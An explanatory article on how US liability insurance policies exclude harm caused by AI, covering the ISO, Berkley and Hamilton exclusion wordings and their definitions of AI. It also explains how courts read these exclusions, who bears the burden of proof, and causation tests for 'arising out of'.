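# How insurance exclusions define harm caused by AI

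## How does a liability policy work, and what does an exclusion do?

Liability insurance covers harm that a business does to other people. In return for a premium, the insurer hires lawyers when someone sues the business and pays the damages if the suit succeeds, up to an agreed amount. In the United States the standard policy is the commercial general liability (CGL) policy, which covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. An exclusion is a clause that removes certain losses from coverage, and an endorsement is a document that changes a policy's terms. Since January 2026 insurers have had standard wording that they can add to the CGL policy by endorsement to exclude harm "arising out of" generative artificial intelligence, the kind of AI that produces text, images or code.

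Suppose a small builder asks a generative AI tool how much load a balcony can carry. The tool gets the figure wrong, the balcony collapses, and an injured guest sues. The builder forwards the complaint to its insurer, which points to an endorsement it added at the last renewal. *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, by the policyholder law firm SDV, lists a flawed AI structural calculation among the risks companies should plan for. People have also begun to sue over injuries. The March 2026 complaint in *Gavalas v. Google* alleges that conversations with the Gemini chatbot contributed to a user's suicide. The allegation has not yet been proved.

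The builder's insurer may be right. To find out, one has to read the policy as a court would.

### The order of reading

Courts read an insurance policy in a fixed order. They first ask whether the grant of coverage applies. If it does, they ask whether an exclusion takes the coverage away, and if one does, whether an exception to the exclusion restores it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court set out these steps in *Cincinnati Insurance Co. v. Ropicky* (2026), a case about rainwater in a private house, and judges read a business's liability policy the same way.

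The grant is the insurer's basic promise. DAN Risk Retention Group's *Commercial General Liability Insurance* (2025), a policy for the diving trade that follows the usual layout, commits the insurer to pay what the policyholder becomes "legally obligated to pay as damages" for bodily injury or property damage. An "occurrence", roughly an accident, must cause the injury. The injury must also happen during the policy period, and the policyholder must not have known of it beforehand. The grant does not depend on which tools the policyholder used. The balcony claim meets these conditions, at least if a bad answer from a deliberately built system counts as an accident.

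An exclusion applies only to claims that the grant covers, and it can remove coverage but never add it. DAN's policy has more than twenty exclusions in its main text and ten more attached as endorsements. Some remove risks that another policy handles better, such as cars or employees' injuries. Others, such as the war exclusion, remove losses that the insurer does not want to cover at this price. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the company's standard AI endorsements, defended exclusions on this ground to Insurance Journal (2026), saying that without them underwriters "might just walk away from the risk".

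An exception narrows an exclusion. DAN excludes injuries that arise from the use of the policyholder's boats, except while a boat is ashore on the policyholder's own premises. The policy therefore covers a claim by a customer whom a boat crushes in the policyholder's yard, but not one by a swimmer whom the same boat hits at sea. Such an exception can affect large sums. In *Ropicky*, the homeowner claimed $1,030,300, and the insurer had paid $12,138.53. The policy excluded loss from construction defects but made an exception for loss "ensuing" from them. The court held that the exception applied to damage from rain coming in through a defect, but left the facts for trial, including whether there was a defect at all.

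The limits come last and set the most that the insurer will pay. Under DAN's wording, the insurer may also stop paying for lawyers once it has spent the limit on judgments, settlements or medical expenses.

### Who has to prove what

The policyholder must prove that the grant of coverage applies, and the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies. If the exclusion has an exception, the policyholder must prove that the exception applies.

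The question of who must prove that an exception to an exclusion applies decided the California Supreme Court case *Aydin Corp. v. First State Ins. Co.* (1998). Aydin made electrical transformers in Palo Alto, where toxic chemicals had contaminated the soil and groundwater. Its liability policies excluded pollution unless the release was "sudden and accidental". The trial judge told the jury that the insurer had to prove the release was *not* sudden and accidental. The jury found that the insurer had failed to prove this, and Aydin won. The Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that Aydin had the burden of proof, and Aydin lost its judgment. The majority reasoned that an exception restores coverage, so the party who must prove coverage must also prove the exception. A company also knows more about its own site than its insurer does. All five other state high courts that had considered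 the question agreed.

Aydin's side made the good objection that almost any exclusion can be rewritten as a broader exclusion with an exception, so insurers could shift the burden of proof just by redrafting. The majority did not really deny this, but replied that different words may well produce a different burden, and that its job was to enforce the words the parties had chosen.

Anyone who drafts an AI exclusion faces the same choice. If it excludes harm from "AI output that no person has reviewed", the insurer would have to prove that nobody checked the balcony figure. If it excludes harm from all AI output "except output that a person has reviewed", the builder would have to prove that somebody did check it, and would probably fail without records. Under a plain exclusion with no exception, the insurer has to show that the tool meets the endorsement's definition and that the injury has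 the required link to the tool. The builder or the software vendor will hold much of that evidence.

### Why doubtful wording counts against the insurer

Insurers write the policies, and most customers accept them without negotiating the wording, so courts resolve real doubt about the wording in the customer's favour. A California appeals court said in 2000, in a passage reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, that an exclusion must be "plain, clear and conspicuous" and that the insurer is liable if any reasonable reading of the policy gives coverage. The rule applies to every part of a policy, including the limit on what the insurer pays. Justia summarises a Montana case in which an insurer argued that its limit was $4 million in total, but the state's Supreme Court found the wording ambiguous and upheld a further $4 million.

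Under the same California passage, an unambiguous exclusion prevails over the grant of coverage. A clause can be very broad and still be clear. To benefit from the rule on ambiguous exclusions, the builder has to show that a reasonable reader could take the endorsement to mean something narrower, not just that the endorsement is harsh.

### Defending a suit and paying a judgment

An insurer under a commercial general liability (CGL) policy has a duty to defend, which means paying for the policyholder's lawyers, and a duty to indemnify, which means paying the judgment or settlement. The AI exclusions affect these two duties differently.

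In *Samsung Fire and Marine Insurance Co. v. RI Settlement Trust* (2026), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court distinguished an insurer's duty to defend from its duty to indemnify. Four plaintiffs alleged that they had been victims of sex trafficking as minors at Philadelphia hotels, and that the operators of one of the hotels, the Roosevelt Inn, had negligently failed to stop it. The court explained that the duty to defend begins when a complaint alleges an injury that is even potentially covered, and that it extends to suits that are "groundless, false, or fraudulent". The duty to indemnify begins only once a court has found the policyholder liable for something the policy covers. To decide whether an insurer must defend, judges compare the "four corners" of the complaint with those of the policy.

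New York's test is similar. In the New York Supreme Court's *Fordham Valentine Associates LLC v. American Casualty Company of Reading, Pennsylvania* (2026), the judge (of what is, in New York, a trial court) asked whether the complaint raised a "reasonable possibility of recovery under the policy". An insurer can therefore have to defend a case in which it will never have to pay a judgment. Mealey's *Judge Finds Insurer Must Defend Contractor Against Defective Pipe Damage Claims* (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered an insurer to defend a piping contractor immediately, but left open whether an exclusion would free it from paying a judgment. For a small firm, the defence may be worth more than the cover for judgments, since the firm would face legal bills even if the plaintiff had no case.

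The four-corners comparison can also hurt the policyholder. Foley & Lardner's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Reaffirms Four-Corners Rule for Insurers' Duty to Defend* describes a company called Water Well, whose insurer refused to defend it because the complaint, as written, fell within two exclusions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court refused to consider Water Well's evidence that neither exclusion applied, and held that the insurer had breached no duty.

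Under a strict version of this rule, the guest's lawyer has a lot of influence over whether the insurer must defend the builder. If the lawyer alleges only that the balcony was too weak, the insurer will struggle to use an AI exclusion to refuse a defence, whatever is in the builder's chat history. If the lawyer alleges that a chatbot produced the figure, the builder may lose the defence even if a human engineer did the calculation.

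### The other policies in the drawer

Most larger firms hold several policies, and which one applies depends mainly on the kind of claim. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'* points out that the legal character of the claim usually matters more than the technology behind it.

- **General liability** covers injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, as above.
- **Errors and omissions (E&O)** covers claims that a professional or technology firm did its work badly. A client who loses money because software failed would claim here.
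- **Directors and officers (D&O)** covers claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it, including shareholder suits over exaggerated statements about AI.
- **Employment practices** covers claims by workers and applicants, for instance that a hiring tool discriminated against them.
- **Cyber** covers data breaches and attacks on computer systems, both the firm's own costs and claims by others.
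- **Crime** covers the firm's own loss of money or property through theft and fraud. Nobody needs to sue for it to pay.

These policies can leave gaps in coverage. According to SDV, technology E&O policies generally exclude bodily injury and property damage, on the assumption that the CGL policy covers them. If the CGL insurer then excludes injuries caused by AI, neither policy may cover them. The builder could also lose coverage because CGL policies can exclude professional services, as DAN's does, and an insurer might argue that a load calculation is one.

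### Silence, standard forms and state filing

Before the new endorsements, a typical CGL policy did not mention AI. Silent coverage is coverage that exists only because a policy neither mentions nor excludes a risk. The term "silent AI" comes from "silent cyber", which described the same situation with computer attacks a few years earlier. Under a silent policy, the builder's claim is treated like any other balcony claim.

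Silent coverage binds an insurer even if it never considered the risk or charged for it. The insurers in the Roosevelt Inn case argued that public policy should release them from any duty over sex trafficking, although their CGL policies had no exclusion for it. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court declined to create an exclusion for a policy "otherwise silent on the subject", reasoning that insurers know how to write exclusions and can set their premiums to match. An insurer that doesn't want silent exposure to AI therefore has to change the policy's text, either to exclude the risk or to cover it expressly, which the trade calls affirmative coverage.

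Much of that text comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), now part of Verisk, which has drafted standard policy language since 1971. Many insurers use its forms unchanged, and others copy them closely, according to Insurance Journal's *How Do You Know If It's an ISO Policy Form?* (2024). One court's reading of an ISO clause can therefore affect many policies. In *Ropicky*, the judges took an insurer's reuse of familiar wording as a sign that it intended the familiar meaning.

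Insurers in the regular ("admitted") market generally file their forms with state regulators before using them. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports a count by Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, of 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. A record in force shows only that an insurer may use the wording. The Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, a guide for independent insurance agents, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that the insurer may attach to risky accounts and leave off others. In July 2026 Lam told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the ISO endorsements. But the count leaves out the non-admitted market, where the exclusions may well be more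 common.

Regulators have shown little resistance to AI exclusions so far. The Big "I" reports an outright rejection rate of under 1% in early 2026. States that objected cited problems such as overbroad wording, missing definitions of generative AI, and clauses that removed the duty to defend.

### Generative models and agents

The builder's tool was a generative model. It answered a question, and a person decided what to do with the answer. An AI agent usually contains the same kind of model, but the surrounding software lets the model act. The agent receives a goal, plans a step, and carries it out by running code, sending a message or making a payment. It then checks the result and plans the next step. The Big "I" compares an agent to "a digital employee with broad system access", whereas an ordinary chatbot is a source of information.

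If the builder had used an agent, it might have calculated the load, ordered the steel and sent the drawings to the subcontractor before anyone looked at the figure. The same wrong number would then have led to the injury through a chain of actions as well as a piece of text. ISO's definition of generative AI is based on the ability to "create content or responses". Some insurers have written their own definitions that list autonomous agents alongside language models and image generators.

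## What do the AI exclusions say, and which systems fall under them?

Insurers have not agreed on what to exclude. Gale (2025) reported in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* that some commercial liability insurers were considering an exclusion for all AI, and others an exclusion for generative AI alone. ISO chose to exclude generative AI, as did Hamilton, a specialty insurer, though Hamilton's exclusion requires a looser link between the AI and the harm. W. R. Berkley, a large American commercial insurer, wrote an "absolute" exclusion for AI in general, and in April 2026 a lawyer presented almost the same text to underwriters in London.

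The trade publication PropertyCasualty360 reprints the ISO forms, and National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reprints Berkley's. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes the key words of Hamilton's. *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (2026), a podcast from the law firm Haynes Boone, quotes a very similar clause from an actual policy but doesn't name the insurer. In the table, the linking phrase is the wording that sets how harm must relate to what is excluded.

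| Wording | What counts as AI | Linking phrase | Whose AI | Policies affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | Any system that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses" | "arising out of" | No actor named | CGL: bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury |
| ISO CG 40 48 | Same | Same | Same | CGL: personal and advertising injury only |
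| ISO CG 35 08 | Same | Same | Same | Separate products/completed operations cover: bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley PC 51380 | "any machine-based system" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" | "any person or entity" | Directors and officers, employment practices, fiduciary |
| London specimen | Same as Berkley | Same as Berkley | Same as Berkley | A model text, tied to no particular policy |
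| Hamilton | "generative artificial intelligence", including tools that answer user prompts | "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" | Someone must use it | Liability policies |
| Unnamed insurer | "generative artificial intelligence" | Same as Hamilton | "the 'insured'" | A policy covering "wrongful acts" |

### ISO excludes a technology

CG 40 47 is only a few lines long. It excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, and it defines generative AI. It doesn't specify whose conduct or what kind of conduct must be involved, whereas the boat exclusion in DAN's diving policy concerns the use of the policyholder's own boats.

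So the exclusion could apply to the builder in the balcony example even if only an outside engineer or a steel supplier used the AI tool. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* reads the ISO forms as applying both to tools a company built itself and to tools it got from someone else, and warns that even incidental use may be enough. Taken literally, the wording could even apply to a business that never used AI. Suppose a stranger reads a false, AI-written story about a shop, comes to the shop angry and injures a customer. An insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI. Whether a court would accept such a weak connection depends on how it reads "arising out of".

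ISO's AI form lacks wording that appears in two other exclusions from the same batch of new forms, one for assault or battery and one for human trafficking. PropertyCasualty360 reprints both. That wording applies the exclusions to "actual" or "alleged" conduct "committed by anyone". It also removes claims that the policyholder failed to prevent the conduct, or was negligent in hiring, training, supervising or monitoring the person responsible.

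A policyholder might argue from the contrast that ISO deliberately left negligent supervision out of the AI exclusion. On that reading, the builder would keep its coverage if the guest sued it for failing to check an engineer's work, even though the engineer had relied on a chatbot. The insurer can reply that the AI exclusion links the injury, rather than the legal claim, to the technology, and that the same wrong figure made the balcony fall whatever legal theory the guest sues under. The insurer's reading seems more natural, but the contrast gives the builder some basis for arguing otherwise.

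The other two ISO forms use the same definition but exclude different things. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), numbered CG 40 48, removes only coverage for personal and advertising injury. A restaurant with this endorsement would lose coverage if its chatbot defamed a rival, but would keep it if an AI-written recipe poisoned a diner. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), numbered CG 35 08, concerns "products/completed operations", meaning injury or damage that a firm's goods or finished work cause after they leave its hands. Rosanes describes this as the coverage a contractor relies on once a job closes. But the form amends only a separate coverage part that some firms buy for that risk. The ordinary CGL policy has its own completed operations cover, so a builder with that policy needs to check for CG 40 47 instead.

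According to an analysis in PropertyCasualty360, ISO's general liability policies never contemplated injuries from generative AI, and the endorsements "clarify this intent". The analysis adds that attaching one will generally reduce coverage, because nothing excluded such injuries before. But if the older policies did not cover these injuries, there would be no coverage to reduce. Policyholder Pulse suggests that companies use this point in disputes over older policies, arguing that if an insurer needed an exclusion in 2026, its 2023 policy presumably covered the harm. This argument helps a policyholder but doesn't settle the matter, because insurers sometimes add words just to remove doubt.

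### Berkley excludes a subject

Berkley's form concerns claims against a company and its leaders, and much of it covers what people do or say in connection with AI. The printed form, PC 51380, amends three kinds of policy: directors and officers, employment practices, and fiduciary liability, which protects the people who run employee benefit plans. National Law Review, Policyholder Pulse and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) all list errors and omissions (E&O) instead of employment practices.

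The discrepancy matters because each type of policy covers different claims. A software company relies on its E&O policy when a customer says that its product failed, so an AI exclusion there could remove the cover it needs most. In an employment practices policy, the exclusion would instead affect a company whose hiring software rejected older applicants. Berkley may well use similar wording elsewhere, but a buyer should go by the form attached to the policy, not the press reports.

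The exclusion starts with any "use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". A list of examples follows, introduced by "including but not limited to", so an act missing from the list can still fall within the exclusion. Several of the examples concern AI that the policyholder neither built nor chose:

- One is a failure "to identify or detect" content that a third party made with AI. If a fraudster clones an executive's voice and persuades the finance department to send money, the shareholders may sue the directors over weak controls. The fraudster's use of AI is enough for the exclusion.
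- Another is any product or service "incorporating" AI that the policyholder sold or merely "utilized". This would cover a payroll package with a prediction feature that nobody at the company knew about.
- A third is the breach of any duty concerning the "detection, identification, or containment" of AI. The form does not define containment. The ordinary meaning would include keeping an agent inside a test environment, so directors could lose coverage for a claim that they let one out.

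Other parts of the form apply even if no AI system caused harm. They exclude claims over a company's statements about AI, including its assessment of threats from "customers, suppliers, competitors, regulators, or any other source". For example, if the directors of a translation agency that uses no AI told investors that machine translation would not hurt sales, and the investors sued after sales collapsed, the exclusion would apply. National Law Review predicts that the form will first be used in suits over "AI washing", where a company has exaggerated its AI abilities to investors.

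Under separate headings, Berkley also excludes claims over violations of AI laws and claims over demands that the company investigate or contain AI risks. Hopkins (2026) presented *AI and Policy Wordings* to the Wordings Forum of the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The slides include an "absolute exclusion" nearly identical to Berkley's, but they list these two headings as lettered items under the heading about a company's *statements*. Read strictly, that version would exclude a breach of an AI law only if the breach consisted of something the company said. The layout is probably a formatting mistake, but if an insurer copied the text into a policy, its customers could argue for this narrower reading. Hopkins presented the text for discussion, and it has no official clause number.

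### Whose use counts

The clause that Haynes Boone quotes applies to claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI, but the use must be "by the 'insured'". The main ISO and Berkley exclusions don't have that limit, so they are broader in this respect.

Suppose a consulting firm buys market research that a freelancer drafted with a chatbot, the research is wrong, and a client sues the firm. ISO's wording names no user, so the exclusion can apply to the freelancer's use (although a CGL policy would not normally cover a client's purely financial loss). Berkley's exclusion applies to use by any person. Under the Haynes Boone clause, the insurer would have to show that the freelancer counts as an insured, or that the firm itself used generative AI at some point. Hamilton's exclusion, as Policyholder Pulse reports it, also requires use of AI.

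If the firm had used a chatbot to polish its own covering letter, however, the insured would have used AI, and the exclusion would depend on whether the client's claim "in any way" involved that use. Haynes Boone thinks the exclusion might apply even if the claim had nothing to do with AI, and advises customers to negotiate. It suggests replacing the whole linking phrase with "for", so that the exclusion removes only claims for the negligent use of AI.

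The Haynes Boone clause and Berkley's also exclude "alleged" use of AI, so an insurer can rely on a plaintiff's accusation that AI was involved, even if the accusation is false. ISO's form doesn't include the word. The difference may be small when a court decides whether the insurer has a duty to defend, because the allegations in the complaint usually control that question anyway. It could be larger once the facts are known. A builder who proves that a human engineer did the calculation has a strong argument against an ISO exclusion, but under wording that excludes any alleged use, the insurer can argue that the exclusion already applied when the plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

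Hamilton's definition is unusual in naming products. Its examples include ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E, according to Policyholder Pulse. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in early 2024. The change probably doesn't hurt the insurer, because the list is not exhaustive, but it shows how quickly such wording becomes outdated.

### Where Berkley's definition comes from

Berkley took its definition of AI from public policy documents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. Berkley's form repeats more than thirty consecutive words of that definition, from "machine-based system" to "physical or virtual environments". The rest of Berkley's definition, about systems that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data", follows the description of generative AI in President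 Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". The revised definition instead refers to objectives that may be "explicit or implicit", so a system can meet it even if it pursues a goal that nobody wrote down. The same is true of the definition in Berkley's form, which is based on the OECD's revision.

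The European Union's AI Act also uses the OECD's language. Hopkins quotes both the Act's definition and the specimen one, and only the Act's requires that a system be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Berkley's form also omits this requirement. A company could argue under the AI Act that a tool with no autonomy is not AI, but it would have more trouble making that argument against Berkley.

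Borrowing a regulator's broad definition creates a deeper problem, because a law relies on other rules to separate serious cases from trivial ones. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on particular uses, such as hiring and medical devices, and places few duties on most other systems. Berkley's exclusion makes no such distinction. It removes coverage whenever a tool meets the definition and the claim has the required link, whether the tool steers a vehicle or sorts mail.

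Policyholder lawyers have criticized the definition as both unclear and too broad. National Law Review calls it open to "a myriad of interpretations" and doubts that anyone but an expert engineer could understand it. Policyholder Pulse objects that, read literally, it covers machine assistance that companies have used for years. These criticisms are hard to reconcile, because the second treats the definition as clear. The first is more useful to a policyholder in court, since a broad clause can still be clear.

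### Six systems under two definitions

The ISO and Berkley definitions differ most over systems that predict, sort or control things without producing text or images. The table gives the more likely reading for six systems. No leading court decision has settled how the definitions apply to any of them.

| System | ISO: "generative artificial intelligence" | Berkley: "Artificial Intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
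| Regression model that estimates timber strength | Probably outside | Probably inside |
| Image classifier on a production line | Unclear, but outside on the better reading | Inside |
| Warehouse robot's controller | Depends on the design | Inside, unless it only repeats fixed movements |
| Chatbot | Inside if it uses a trained model | Inside if it uses a trained model, and probably if scripted |
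| Agent with payment access | Inside | Inside |
| Ordinary software that an AI wrote | Software outside, the AI that wrote it inside | Software may be outside, but writing it was a "use" of AI |

A **regression model** is a formula fitted to past data. A timber merchant might use one to estimate the strength of a beam from its density and moisture. The model learns from data, so it meets the first half of ISO's definition. It is unclear whether an estimate of strength is "content" or a "response". Statisticians do call the quantity that a regression predicts the "response variable", but a builder reading the endorsement would see the label "generative" with examples such as text, images and code, and conclude that the form means something else.

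Berkley's definition lists "predictions" first among the outputs that count, so the regression looks like AI. The merchant could still argue that a fixed formula does not "infer" anything. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the AI Act give this argument some support. They place some uses of linear and logistic regression outside a very similar definition because those uses go no further than basic data processing. The guidelines do not bind an American court, but they suggest that reasonable readers can disagree.

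**Image classifier.** *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains why insurers are worried about AI with the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line. The system passes a whole run of defective goods before anyone notices, which leads to thousands of claims instead of one. The article goes on to describe CG 40 47, but that exclusion probably would not exclude those claims.

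A conventional image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "pass" or "reject". A court that resolves doubt in the customer's favour should treat it as outside the exclusion. An insurer would call the label a response, and in everyday English it is one. But if any output is a response, every trained system that produces output is "generative", and the word no longer separates one kind of system from another. Computer scientists usually distinguish generative models from classifiers for this reason.

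The answer changes if the factory does the same job with a general-purpose model that can read images and write text. ISO's definition concerns what a system has "the ability" to do and does not require it to have created any content on the occasion in question. So a model that can write essays meets the definition even when it only outputs "pass" or "reject". Two factories with identical losses could get different answers because their suppliers chose different software, perhaps without telling them.

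Under Berkley's definition, both inspection systems are AI because they produce predictions or decisions. But the injured customers' claims would normally go to a general liability policy, and Berkley's form amends other types of policy. The form would apply if shareholders sued the directors over the recall.

**Warehouse robot.** Robots that move the same boxes can be classified differently under ISO's definition. A robot that follows routes written by a programmer is outside it because nobody trained the robot on data. A second robot, which learned to steer from recorded examples, is a doubtful case, since its motor commands are "responses" to its sensors in the same loose sense as the classifier's labels. A third uses a language model to interpret instructions and plan its work. It is inside the definition because it can produce text, even if the injury came from a badly timed turn that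 involved no text.

Berkley's definition does not require a system to be trained or to learn. The system must infer how to produce outputs, such as "decisions", that can affect a physical environment. A robot that works out a route round an obstacle seems to meet that test, even if a programmer wrote every rule it follows, while a conveyor arm that repeats one movement does not. A good deal of ordinary industrial equipment falls between these examples, and it is hard to say which of it a court would count as AI.

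**Chatbot.** A modern chatbot clearly fits both definitions. An older one that picks from answers an employee wrote falls outside ISO's because it was not trained on data. Berkley's form also excludes claims over promises made by "a chatbot or virtual customer service agent". A company with a scripted bot could argue that this item is only an example of using "Artificial Intelligence", so the bot must still meet the general definition. The insurer would answer that the item names chatbots without conditions. The insurer's reading is slightly better, because customers do not usually know or care how a chatbot picks its words.

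An AI agent that pays invoices almost always contains a language model, so it falls within ISO's definition. This may matter little under a CGL policy, because paying the wrong supplier causes no injury or property damage and the policy would not have covered the loss anyway. The exclusion matters if the agent orders the wrong cleaning chemical and a visitor is burned. Under Berkley's form, the lost money alone matters, because investors may sue the directors over it and the agent's choice of whom to pay is plainly a "decision".

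**Ordinary software that an AI wrote.** Suppose a programmer asks an AI tool to write the code for an automatic door, and a fault in that code closes the door on someone's hand. The program is a few hundred lines of fixed instructions. It doesn't learn from data and can't generate content, so it is not generative AI.

The insurer would argue that the injury arose out of the AI tool that wrote the door's code, and ISO's definition does list "code" among the things generative AI creates. The dispute would then depend on how the linking phrase is read and on whether the insurer can show that an AI wrote the faulty lines, perhaps years after a supplier delivered them. Berkley's wording makes the connection easier to establish, because its listed examples include "the generation, creation, or dissemination of any content" with AI, by anyone. This may prove the most important of the six systems,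 because robots and payment agents are still special purchases, while nearly every business has software, and more and more of that software will have been developed with some use of AI.

### One category for images and agents

ISO's single definition of "generative artificial intelligence" covers systems with very different risks. CG 40 47 applies equally to a florist who makes advertisements with an image generator and a water company whose agent opens valves. The agent meets the definition because it can create content, although the danger comes from the actions it can take.

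*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines AI agents by the consequential actions they take with little or no human oversight. An insurer with a definition like this could exclude the water company's agent and still cover the florist, or charge the two businesses different premiums. Trout and colleagues want insurers to work towards consistent, durable definitions, using model language from bodies such as ISO. They would keep exclusions for dangers that insurers cannot yet handle, such as the failure of an AI provider that many customers depend on.

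One advantage of ISO's simple definition is that coverage doesn't depend on whether a product is a chatbot or an agent. Many products now fall somewhere between the two, such as a writing assistant that can also send the email it has drafted, or a coding tool that runs its own code. If coverage depended on the distinction, lawyers would argue over every such product. The drawback is that ISO's form excludes many harmless tools along with the risky ones.

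The definition might also prove too narrow. If engineers build agents that learn to act but cannot produce text, images or code, a policyholder could argue that these agents create neither content nor responses. The definitions that expressly name autonomous agents would avoid this problem, but the Big "I" expects litigation over the line between a standard chatbot and an autonomous agent. It also reports that Insuraviews, a company that analyses insurers' filings, said in a webinar that the definitions do not distinguish between a company's internal tools and services it buys from others.

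Other definitions, several of which Hopkins collected for the London underwriters, would include different systems. A Lloyd's Market Association study of professional liability defines generative AI as a "deep learning algorithm" that produces content in response to a user. The timber merchant's regression would clearly fall outside that definition. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, described AI as "a technology that is autonomous", which fits the warehouse robot better than a chatbot that only responds to questions. The insurer's choice of definition therefore decides many more cases than a casual reader of the policy would expect.

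### How far the exclusions have spread

ISO published its generative AI forms in July 2025, and insurers began filing them with state regulators a month later. Trades Coverage counted 4,078 records, of which 2,369, or about 58%, were in force by July 31, 2026. Rosanes reports that new supporting filings hit a monthly peak of 413 in February, and that 3,955 of the records concerned lines that contractors and small businesses commonly buy, including general liability, umbrella and E&O policies.

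These large numbers count filing records, not policies. An insurer that files one form in forty states creates many records before any customer has the exclusion, and one record may apply to thousands of policies. The title of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, refers to policies, but the figure in the article is again the 2,369 filing records. According to the article, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April 2026 to use the ISO forms or their own wording.

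Insuraviews looked at filings from January 1 to April 21, 2026. According to the Big “I”, the presenters found that seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the generative AI exclusions, with Liberty Mutual and AXA alone accounting for almost 28%. The presenters took this concentration as a sign of ISO's influence and of coordinated drafting.

About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after the main liability policy has reached its limit. A business can therefore have less coverage than it realizes. Suppose the builder has a $1 million CGL policy without an AI exclusion and a $5 million excess policy with one. If the injured guest wins $3 million, the excess insurer could refuse to pay the last $2 million.

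State regulators approved just over 41% of the filings in the Insuraviews data and rejected very few. Some states let an insurer use a form if regulators don't reject it within a fixed period, so the lack of an approval doesn't mean that regulators resisted the filing. The presenters said that regulators usually reject new kinds of exclusion more often than this, and thought that regulators saw these exclusions as an ordinary tool for managing risk.

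Customers may resist AI exclusions more than regulators have. Alana McMullin of Lathrop GPM, who represents clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected rapid adoption in most types of policy. But she thought some insurers would hold back, because a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive when nearly every business uses AI, and others would prefer to charge extra and keep the risk. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the large insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers have an interest here, since they must sell the policies and explain the gaps.

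The Insuraviews presenters expect the wording to divide, as cyber wording did, with some insurers keeping blanket exclusions and others restoring coverage for AI that a customer has disclosed and can audit. If insurers write the restored coverage as an exception to the exclusion, the customer will usually have to prove that the exception applies. A builder hoping to rely on that coverage would need to know which of its tools contain AI, and its engineer and suppliers would need to know the same about theirs.

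## How close a link does "arising out of" require?

ISO's main AI exclusion, CG 40 47, removes coverage for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI but does not specify how large a part the AI must have played. Most accidents have several causes, so this will matter in many claims. American courts have interpreted the phrase for more than seventy years, mostly in cases about cars, assaults and guns, and their interpretations still differ from state to state.

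Suppose a contractor has just finished a public hall. An AI tool calculated too small a size for the main roof beam. The contractor's engineer approved that size, and one of the contractor's installers left out some of the bolts that hold the beam to its supports. The roof collapses, and the injured visitors win $4 million. The contractor's CGL policy has a $5 million limit and CG 40 47 attached, and no other exclusion applies.

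Unless the two sides settle, the insurer will owe either the whole $4 million or none of it. Farella Braun + Martel's *New California Supreme Court Decision Reaffirms Concurrent Proximate Cause Rule* explains that someone can be liable for all the damage from an accident even if their conduct was one of several causes. A court therefore has no obvious way to split the $4 million so that the insurer pays for the damage caused by the missing bolts and the contractor pays for the damage caused by the small beam.

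The broker Gallagher gives a similar example in *What construction companies should know*. If an error in an AI-assisted calculation contributes to a structural failure, the insurer may argue that the loss arises out of AI, even though the contractor's staff reviewed and approved the work. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how the state's courts read "arising out of".

### Four tests

The loosest test requires some causal connection between the excluded thing and the injury. Under the but-for test, the injury must be one that would not have happened without the excluded thing. A third test requires a substantial connection. The strictest requires proximate cause, the standard courts use to decide who is liable for an accident. Roughly, the injury must be a natural and foreseeable result, with no independent event breaking the causal chain.

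Florida uses the loosest test, which requires "some causal connection, or relationship" but not proximate cause. Several cities sued the gunmaker Taurus over the cost of treating and policing gun violence, alleging among other things that it made more guns than lawful buyers wanted and knew that criminals would get the rest. Taurus's commercial general liability policies excluded injury "arising out of your product". The company argued that the suits concerned its business practices, not its guns. In *Taurus Holdings, Inc. v. United States Fidelity and Guaranty Company* (2005), the Florida Supreme Court held that the exclusion applied because every injury came from the firing of a gun.

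Insurers can easily meet this test. Carlton Fields' *Arising Tide for Insurers* describes a federal appeal, decided under Florida law, over money transferred in 2009. The policy excluded claims arising from earlier wrongful acts. The court held that the exclusion applied because earlier misconduct had led to the insolvency behind the claims, so the insurer did not have to pay toward a $15 million settlement.

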